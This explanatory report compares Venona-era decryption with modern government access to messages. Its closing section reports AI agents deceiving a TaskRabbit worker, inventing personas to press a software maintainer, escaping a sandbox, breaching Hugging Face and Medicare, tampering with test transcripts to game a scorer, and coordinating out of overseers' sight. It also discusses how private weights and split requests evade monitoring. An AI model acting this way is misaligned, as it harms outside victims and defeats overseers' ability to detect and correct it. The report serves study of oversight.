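Reading messages quickly made it easier to check what they meant. If a decrypt showed that an agent would arrive by a certain ship, the British could meet the ship. Meredith Gardner, by contrast, had to work out who LIBERAL was from descriptions several years old, after the people concerned had changed jobs, moved house or left the country. The agents' own reports could still be false, however quickly the British read them. Mowry judges that the information in Abwehr and SD messages ranged from completely inaccurate to substantially accurate, partly because so much of it came from paid agents.

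A leak also did more damage when codebreakers were reading current traffic. Arlington Hall kept working on its old telegrams after William Weisband's betrayal. But the Coast Guard needed to read new messages, and the Germans could change the cipher as soon as they learned that somebody in Brazil had been reading earlier ones.

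## Getting messages from commercial platforms today

Most people now send messages through companies that keep at least some data about them, so instead of intercepting a signal, a government can order a company to hand the data over. The rules depend on the country and on which data the government wants.

| Power | Who approves it | What the state gets | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US subpoena | Usually a prosecutor or investigator | Name, payment details, log-in times | No general deadline |
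| US court order | Judge | Other account records, such as who wrote to whom | No general deadline |
| US search warrant | Judge | Stored messages | No general deadline |
| Section 702 | A special court approves yearly rules; analysts choose targets | Foreigners' messages | Continuous once analysts add a target |
| British interception warrant | Minister, then a judicial commissioner | Messages and data about them | In urgent cases the commissioner reviews it afterwards |
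| EU production order | Judge, or a prosecutor for basic account data | Account data or messages | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |

### American warrants and court orders

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 provides the first three powers in the table. For a warrant, investigators must show a judge probable cause to believe that the account contains evidence of a crime. For an order covering records without content, they need only give specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant to an investigation. While applying for either, they can tell the company to preserve the account for 90 days, and can renew the request once. A warrant can also cover other stored text, such as an AI company's logs of its users' conversations.

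Courts have made some of these rules stricter. The Act let police obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Justice Department and the large email companies now follow that ruling nationwide. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's past location records.

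Police need a wiretap order to read messages as people send them. To get one, they must show that other methods have failed or probably would fail. The order lasts up to 30 days.

Civil-liberties groups and companies object most to the secrecy. A judge can forbid a company from telling a customer about a demand. Microsoft sued over this in 2016, after receiving nearly 2,600 such orders in eighteen months, more than two-thirds of them with no end date. The government replied that a suspect who learned of a search could destroy evidence or flee. In 2017 the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit most of these orders to a year, and Microsoft dropped its case.

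### Data held in another country

In 2013 Microsoft refused to obey an American warrant for emails that it stored in Dublin. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act of 2018. An American company must now hand over data it controls, wherever it stores them.

The Act also allows agreements that let foreign police send orders directly to American companies. The older route, a request from one government to another, took about ten months on average. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The Justice Department told Congress that Britain had made more than 20,000 requests by October 2024, nearly all for live interception, while the United States had sent 63 to British companies.

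Critics object that no American judge has to find probable cause before a company complies with a British order. Supporters reply that the orders must concern serious crime, that a judge or other independent authority in Britain must be able to review them, and that they may not target Americans or anyone in the United States.

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, works in a similar way. An authority in one member state can send a production order directly to a company's representative in another. For content and most traffic data, the suspected crime must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, though some offences, such as certain cybercrimes, qualify whatever their maximum sentence. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

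Digital-rights groups such as EDRi argued that this leaves private companies to judge whether a foreign order is lawful. In response, the EU required authorities that order content or traffic data to notify the country where the company has its representative. That country can refuse the order on limited grounds. Notification is not required if the crime took place in the issuing country and the suspect lives there. The regulation also covers encrypted data but does not oblige companies to decrypt it.

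### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the surveillance court to approve the kinds of intelligence they want and the procedures for choosing targets and handling data. The court has approved four subjects: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, drug trafficking. After the court approves, the government can send companies written directives.

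An analyst who wants to collect from an email address or phone number must record why its user is probably a foreigner abroad with relevant intelligence. No judge reviews the choice of target beforehand. A foreign intelligence officer who ran agents through an American email service would be an obvious target. The agencies could not target his agent if she were American or living in the United States, but they would still collect the messages she exchanged with him.

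Email and messaging providers hand over messages to and from a target's account. Slides leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that some providers could also alert the NSA when a target logged on. *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026) explains that the government can also compel access to the internet's backbone, its main cables and switches. The NSA once used the backbone to collect messages that merely mentioned a target's address, but it stopped in 2017, and Congress has since banned the practice.

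### Section 702 after its expiry date

The law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress postponed the date twice, but Democrats then refused to support another extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was President Trump's choice as acting intelligence director. The House rejected a short extension 198 to 218, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

The surveillance has nevertheless continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders and directives remain valid until they expire. The surveillance court approved another year of collection on 17 March 2026, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Congress had still not renewed the law by 20 November 2026. That day, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that senior Democrats on the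 intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress met.

Some telephone companies warned that they might stop cooperating after the lapse, but they would probably lose in court. When an earlier version of the law expired in 2008, the surveillance court ruled that it could still enforce directives issued before then. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) gives the fine for refusing as $250,000 a day. According to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, from the newsletter Banner and Backbone, intelligence director Jay Clayton testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

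The latest official counts are in ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the intelligence director's office:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Search terms about Americans, FBI | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Search terms about Americans, NSA, CIA and counterterrorism centre | 7,845 | 7,724 |

The FBI's years run from December to November. The first row may overstate the number of people, because the agencies count each address as a separate target until they learn that the same person uses more than one.

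If Congress does not act by March, the government will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2025 it had such orders for about 606 targets. The agencies could probably justify orders for many foreign spies, but they could hardly prepare hundreds of thousands of applications.

### Searches for Americans' messages

Critics object mainly that the FBI can search the collected messages for an American's name or address without a warrant. Few object to collecting a foreign official's email. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, testified that the FBI had made baseless searches for protesters, journalists, campaign donors and members of Congress. From 2018 to 2024 the law required a warrant in a small class of criminal investigations, and she said that the FBI never obtained one.

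The government replies that it already holds the messages lawfully, and that searching them can identify Americans whom foreign hackers or terrorists are targeting. It also says that 63 per cent of articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 used Section 702 information. That figure is a good argument for collecting the messages, but little evidence of the value of searching them for Americans. The courts have not settled the matter. A federal judge in Brooklyn ruled that the FBI should have obtained a warrant to search for one defendant's messages, but still allowed the evidence.

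The number of terms the FBI searches for has fallen sharply from 57,094 in 2023. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) attributes much of the drop to rules that Congress added in 2024, and finds that 98.5 per cent of searches in the first months under those rules complied. This was a staff report, and Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that the board had lost all but one of its members the year before.

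The published counts may also be too low. In its unpublished March 2026 ruling, the surveillance court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts narrow a wider search to one American's messages. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court considered such filtering a search for that person, which should have had a written justification and approval. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the agencies therefore left these searches out of their annual totals.

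The board's staff thought the FBI's filter had probably done little harm to privacy, because the wider search had usually found the same messages already. But an analyst with thousands of results may never read a particular American's messages until a filter picks them out. The staff's argument also does not show that the totals are complete.

### Collection in bulk

In the board's view, Section 702 is not bulk collection, because analysts choose each target. Under a presidential order, American agencies can collect in bulk abroad without the surveillance court's approval if they cannot get the intelligence by targeting and need it for one of six purposes, such as countering terrorism or espionage.

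Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 also allows bulk interception of communications that people outside the British Isles send or receive. A minister signs the warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's earlier system had violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of the government authorised it. But the judges accepted the government's argument that a state may need bulk interception to find threats it does not yet know about.

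### Britain's order to Apple

An interception warrant is of little use if the company cannot read the messages. The British government can therefore issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the means of obeying future warrants. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the company has applied. The company does not have to hand over messages under the notice itself, and it is not allowed to reveal that the notice exists.

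In early 2025 the press reported that Apple had received a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most iCloud data. In February Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users instead of building a way around the encryption. This gave British investigators part of what they wanted, because Apple can decrypt the backups of people who do not have the setting.

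Apple also complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance. The Home Office wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, citing its policy of neither confirming nor denying individual notices, but the tribunal refused. The order covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a later court filing listed in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

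In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US intelligence director, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The *Financial Times* later reported a new notice limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's case that autumn because circumstances had changed. Figueiredo (2026) observes in *End of Apple's UK encryption dispute sheds little light* that other companies therefore learned little about what a notice can demand. In August 2026 Liberty (2026), a British civil-liberties group, announced that Apple had brought a second complaint.

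Liberty and Privacy International object that a weakness built for the police would also be available to criminals and hostile states. The British government replies that it needs evidence of terrorism and child abuse, and that officials would still need a warrant to read anybody's data. But the warrant requirement would not stop someone else from finding and using the same weakness.

### What end-to-end encryption leaves

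With end-to-end encryption, the company carries messages that only the users' devices can decrypt. A warrant served on the company therefore cannot produce their text, but other sources may remain:

- **Account data.** In 2016 a federal grand jury demanded records from the makers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. For the account concerned they could provide only the date it was created and the date it last connected.
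- **Contacts.** An FBI guide from 2021 describes WhatsApp as a much richer source. A warrant could produce a user's contacts, and another kind of order could show whom the user was messaging, with updates every fifteen minutes.
- **Backups.** A phone may copy its messages to online storage that the company can read. Turning off your own backup does not help if the person you write to has one.
- **Devices.** Messages must be readable on the sender's and recipient's phones, so police who seize or hack either one can bypass the encryption. Either user can also simply show them the messages.

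A spy who uses such an app can therefore hide what he writes and still reveal whom he writes to. Apps differ a lot in how much they reveal about a user's contacts, so one cannot tell from the label "end-to-end encrypted" how much a company could hand over.

### EncroChat, Sky ECC and ANOM

European police and the FBI obtained messages in bulk from three encrypted phone services popular with criminals, without having to break the encryption mathematically.

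| | EncroChat | Sky ECC | ANOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Police software on the phones | Police stored traffic, then obtained keys | The FBI secretly ran the service |
| Size | 32,477 phones in 122 countries | About 170,000 users | More than 12,000 phones |
| Messages | About 115 million conversations | About 1 billion | 27 million |
| Live reading ended | June 2020 | March 2021 | June 2021 |

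EncroChat sold modified phones and charged about 1,500 euros for a six-month contract. French police found its servers in Roubaix and, on 1 April 2020, began using them to send customers software disguised as a phone update. The software copied what was stored on each phone and then collected new messages. EncroChat discovered it in June and told customers to throw their phones away. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported that the investigation had led to 6,558 arrests by June 2023.

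With Sky ECC, police stored messages before they could read them, as Arlington Hall had. French investigators began copying traffic at the company's servers in June 2019. Dutch specialists later found a way to extract the keys from the phones, which let police decrypt many of the stored messages. By mid-February 2021, they were reading new messages live. When police made the first mass arrests that March, Belgian officials said investigators had decrypted about half of the billion messages collected.

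The FBI set up ANOM after it closed another encrypted phone company in 2018. An informant who was developing a new phone offered it to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence, and distributors who did not know about the FBI's role sold it to criminals. The app secretly attached a key to every message and sent a copy to a server that the police controlled. A court in another country, reportedly Lithuania, authorised the collection there, and the FBI received the messages three times a week. It did not read messages from phones in the United States, though Australian police checked these for threats to life. By the time the operation ended, police had made more than 800 arrests.

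### Challenges to the evidence

British defendants argued that the EncroChat messages were inadmissible because British law generally bars intercepted communications from criminal trials. In 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that juries could see the messages because the software had copied them from the phones' memory, not while they were being transmitted.

Defendants elsewhere complained that France had classified details of the software as a defence secret, which prevented their experts from testing it. France's Constitutional Council upheld the secrecy rules in 2022. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that German prosecutors could request messages France already held. It also ruled that a court must exclude evidence that is likely to be decisive if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively. Two British men took France to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected their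 applications because they had not first used the remedies available in French courts.

The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that Dutch judges should normally trust that France collected the EncroChat and Sky ECC messages lawfully. Defence lawyers object that nobody then checks the operation properly, because the French courts are dealing with different defendants. Prosecutors reply that cooperation would collapse if every country re-examined its neighbours' warrants. That is a sensible reason not to repeat the French proceedings, but it gives a Dutch defendant no way to find out whether his messages are complete.

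Critics of ANOM objected that the FBI had supplied criminals with a tool for planning crimes. Officials replied that the messages had let them act on about 150 threats to people's lives. In Australia, defendants argued that copying the messages was illegal interception. Parliament passed a law in 2024 declaring that it was not, and the High Court upheld that law in October 2025.

### Storing encrypted traffic for later

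An agency that stores today's encrypted messages is unlikely to find the weakness that Arlington Hall exploited, because modern apps create new keys for each conversation.

Most do this with a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In a small example, two phones publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. One secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the sixth power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The other secretly picks 15, does the same and sends 19. The first phone then raises 19 to the sixth power, and the second raises 8 to the fifteenth. Both divide by 23 and get a remainder of 2, so they share a secret number that neither has sent.

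An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19. To find the shared number, he must work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. This is easy with small numbers, but no ordinary computer could do it in a useful time with the enormous numbers used in practice. The phones then delete their secret numbers, so someone who seizes the phones later cannot recalculate the key.

Venona depended on pairs of messages encrypted with the same key. Modern keys are so long that two random ones will practically never match, and the software also changes the key or adds a different number for each message. Faulty software can still reuse a key, as the Soviets did. In 2017 the Belgian researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could trick Wi-Fi devices into using the same key digits twice. Subtracting one encrypted message from the other would then remove the key, as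 it did at Arlington Hall.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that a large quantum computer could use to work backwards quickly from the 8 to the secret 6. An agency that had recorded the exchange could then recalculate the key and read the conversation. Deleting the secret numbers would not prevent this, because the computer could recover them from the recording. A properly used one-time pad would still be safe, because its security does not depend on a calculation being hard.

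Nobody knows when such a machine will exist. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that one with fewer than a million imperfect quantum bits could break an RSA-2048 key, another common type, in under a week. In 2019 he had co-written an estimate of 20 million. Both figures were far beyond the machines publicly known in 2025. If each key took days to break, an agency would have to choose which conversations to open. Signal repeats its key exchange as people reply to each other, so reading a long conversation would mean breaking many keys.

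The remedy is to exchange keys using problems that no known quantum method solves quickly. The American standards agency NIST published its first standard for this, ML-KEM, in August 2024, along with two standards for digital signatures. Signal had already added a quantum-resistant exchange in 2023, and Apple's iMessage followed in early 2024. Browsers have adopted such exchanges too, and by October 2025 they protected more than half of the web traffic from human users that reached Cloudflare, a large internet company.

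Other systems will take longer. NIST's draft timetable would end approval of the older methods in 2035, and Britain's cyber security agency wants organisations to finish changing over by the same year. Digital signatures are less urgent, because forging them in the future would not reveal old messages. The new key exchanges protect only messages sent after a service adopts them, so any earlier traffic that an agency has stored will remain vulnerable.

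## Would an AI's messages to human operatives be exposed?

An AI system cannot collect a parcel or photograph a building, but it can write to a person who will. It might pursue a hidden aim, its own or its user's, by directing people over email, chat or freelance task sites, much as a residency directed its agents. More organisations would then handle readable copies of its instructions than ever handled a residency's, but it is much less certain that anyone would read them in time.

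### The nearest real cases

No public source confirms that an AI system has run a covert network of people, so any answer is partly an inference from similar events.

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, outside researchers tested whether the model could get help from a person. With some assistance from them, it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a picture puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The deception worked, but it involved one person and one small task, and the researchers were watching.

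The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a more serious case. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise, and Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

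The agent was trying to trick people rather than employ them, and AISI could not tell how far the agent had treated the exercise as fictional. But it wrote to strangers under false names to get something done, without being told to deceive anyone.

### One instruction, from model to person

In an invented example, an agent offers 40 dollars on a task site for photographs of the delivery entrance to an office building. The agent's model runs on an AI company's servers. The user's software sends the model a prompt containing the user's standing instructions and a record of the agent's actions so far. The model produces written reasoning, the text of the advertisement and a command to post it. The software carries out the command, the site stores the advertisement, and a photographer reads it on his phone. He uploads the pictures and the site pays him.

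His reply then goes back to the AI company. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the software usually resends the earlier conversation each time, or the company stores it and adds it back. A single request late in an operation could contain instructions to several people, their replies and the agent's reasoning about them. Some software shortens old conversations, so even a late request may be incomplete.

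| Place | Readable text | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's servers | Prompts, reasoning, instructions and replies | The user's real name |
| User's own software | Often the same | Anything the user has deleted |
| Task site or messaging service | Instructions and replies, unless end-to-end encrypted | The purpose |
| Operative's phone | His own instructions and replies | Who or what sent them |
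| Payment record | Names, amounts and dates | The instructions |

The records in the first two rows resemble headquarters-to-station traffic because they may cover every operative. Those from the task site and the phone are closer to handler-to-agent traffic. An investigator who could choose only one of these records should ask for the AI company's.

A Soviet residency used its own pads to encipher each telegram before RCA received it. But a company that hosts an AI model has the text of each message from the start, because the model composes it on the company's machines. Encrypting the message afterwards would hide it from the messaging service but would not remove the earlier copy. Even in an end-to-end encrypted chat, the agent's software at one end passes the photographer's replies to the model as readable text.

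All this follows from how hosted models work. The text does not necessarily survive, though, because a company can process a message and then delete it.

### What AI companies keep and read

How long a company keeps text depends on the customer. Under its published terms in 2025, OpenAI normally kept text from customers' own programs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but exempted some approved customers. It kept ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them, and then for up to another 30 days. Under terms introduced that autumn, Anthropic keeps an ordinary user's conversations for up to five years if the user lets it train models on them. Otherwise it usually keeps them for 30 days, though it can keep a conversation for up to two years if its systems flag it for breaking the rules. An agent's messages might therefore disappear within weeks, whereas the Army's copies of Soviet telegrams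 sat in boxes for decades.

A court can override these limits. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers were suing it over copyright. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September. Until then, the order would have preserved a covert agent's output too, unless the agent used an exempt account, but it could not recover anything OpenAI had already deleted.

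Investigators have also begun to seek prompts directly. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it believed was the first known American warrant for OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. A suspect in a child-abuse case had told an undercover agent what he typed into ChatGPT, so investigators already had some of the text and wanted to find the account behind it. A copy of an instruction on an operative's phone might likewise help them find the sender.

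Companies also look for abuse themselves, mostly with automated filters that pass suspicious accounts to staff. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with Claude doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic noticed the attack in mid-September, investigated for ten days, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. By then a few of the intrusions had succeeded. The operators had told Claude they were testing defences, and had split the attack into small requests that each looked harmless.

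In that case people were directing an AI, not the other way around. It is still good evidence that a company can catch a covert operation from what passes through its model. But it does little to show how often companies succeed, because they can report only the operations they find.

### Recorded in May, understood in July

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing them on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, and they were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead they left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages and used flaws in the store to reach the internet. They attacked Hugging Face while looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. The agents were writing to each other rather than to people, but OpenAI's account shows how long readable messages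 can go without anyone acting on them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message, asking for a missing file |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After the store crashes, staff find that agents had gained administrator control and take it offline |
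| 8 July | With testing under way again, agents start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | Another alert reports unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |

The first message was therefore on OpenAI's servers two months before the break-in, and staff had come across the message board at least twice. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

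Part of the explanation is that OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring the written reasoning of models that its staff used for programming, and gave less attention to research tests. It has since extended the monitoring and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident closely.

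Another intrusion went unnoticed for longer. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, and staff there first saw the email the next day.

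Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that OpenAI was reviewing tests going back to November 2025. It must therefore have kept some records of its own tests for most of a year, much longer than the 30 days it keeps many customers' text. Records of an AI that misbehaved inside a laboratory might last longer than records of one running from a customer's account.

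| Incident | Began | Discovered | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual network traffic |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | An alert, then a match between stolen credentials |
| Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | A review of old records |

None of these discoveries began with someone reading an agent's messages as it sent them. At AISI, an agent's traffic over an anonymity network triggered a general security alarm. Once alerted, staff stopped every run within an hour. The maintainer had challenged the malicious code in public, but AISI found the agent through the alarm.

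Discovery may be getting faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's statement that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time. He said this let it warn the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours.

### What the stored messages revealed

Once OpenAI knew where to look, outside investigators could reconstruct a great deal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three people from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

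The messages were mostly in clipped English, often in capitals with underscores between the words. Agents signed them with names they had chosen, and the investigators could trace almost any message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The investigators estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board that week. Meredith Gardner worked from far patchier texts and never had a record of what the sender was thinking.

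Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports, however, that OpenAI asked the investigators to review only events from 7 to 13 July. That excluded the messages in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Some agents had also communicated through other channels that the copy did not cover.

The investigators could not have read that much text unaided in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, using computing that would have cost about $400,000. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They produced more than a thousand pages, but they overlooked a large amount of data at one point and tended to accept an agent's own account of events. METR found no sign that they had lied but could not rule it out.

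METR also found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions, apparently as small tests. But OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found the alterations in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, so the two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant different logs.

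OpenAI's wider search for misbehaviour covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 processors and costs more than 500,000 dollars a day, according to Information Age. OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had checked "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. So companies can search very large archives, but both searches followed the Hugging Face attack, and a company with no reason for suspicion might not pay for one.

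### What would make exposure less likely

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run those models privately instead of on a company's servers. No AI company can then keep a log, notice abuse or answer a warrant. Readable text still exists on the operator's machine, as it did inside the Soviet consulate. Police who seize the machine may uncover the whole operation, but they first have to learn that it exists and find the machine.

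Until then, investigators would have to rely on the task site, the payment records and the operatives' phones. If the operator also used end-to-end encryption, the messaging service could not supply the text either. Running the model privately reduces exposure more than encryption alone does, because it removes the outside record most likely to describe the whole network.

An instruction can also be readable without looking suspicious. A request for photographs of a delivery entrance could come from a surveyor or an insurer, and neither the task site nor the photographer would see what other people had been asked to do. An AI company might have all the requests, but so did Anthropic in the GTG-1002 case, and the operators still made some progress. A filter that judges each request separately will miss a plan that is visible only when the requests are read together.

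Monitoring may also work less well on a system that expects it. The ExploitGym agents assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and at least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. OpenAI had not set up that check. The agents seldom wrote about deceiving human investigators. They also seemed uninterested in changing their written reasoning, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

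The most candid part of the record may therefore have survived because the agents did not expect anyone to check it. An AI system that expected checks might put less of its plan into words, although that is speculation. It would still have to send people instructions they could understand. It also could not normally erase copies on servers outside its control, just as Moscow could not recall its telegrams after Weisband's and Philby's warnings. However, agents did gain administrator control of OpenAI's package store, and METR thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that they had altered the message board.

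Human operatives would bring a risk that the OpenAI agents did not face, because people can become suspicious, demand more money or go to the authorities, as Elizabeth Bentley did. During AISI's exercise, a member of the public who suspected a piece of code opened it in a secure environment instead of running it normally. By contrast, METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none did so. METR describes one plan to email a real researcher to ask for data, which another agent vetoed as social engineering.

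But an informer can reveal only what he knows, and a photographer who answered one advertisement might know only a username and the address of a building.

### Who sent the message

The operative would probably be the easiest person to name. Task sites usually need his bank details to pay him, and a phone number may also identify him. By comparison, the FBI needed almost three years after Gardner's first report to identify LIBERAL. But naming the photographer would not prove that he had knowingly helped anyone, since he might have thought he was working for an estate agent.

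Identifying the model is harder, because a message from an AI can look like one from a person. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and told Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and a storage account that the agents had used.

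This was Willison's favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). It shows that attribution can depend on comparing the victim's records with the AI company's. If the model had been privately run, the victim would have had no AI company's records to compare with its own.

Even when a company knows which of its models sent a message, it may not know who was using the model, because an account holder can give a false name. Anthropic was confident that the group GTG-1002 was sponsored by the Chinese state, but it published little evidence that outsiders could check.

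Intent is the hardest part to establish, because a harmful instruction might come from the user or from something the model learned in training. The ExploitGym agents had orders to use only a specified weakness in each target, so OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. But the agents also received requests from other agents, and METR thinks they may have treated these as instructions.

OpenAI and METR describe the motive for the attack slightly differently, even though both studied the same incident and had the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI writes that the models tried to find or steal solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Investigators who had only the messages on an operative's phone would have much less evidence of motive.
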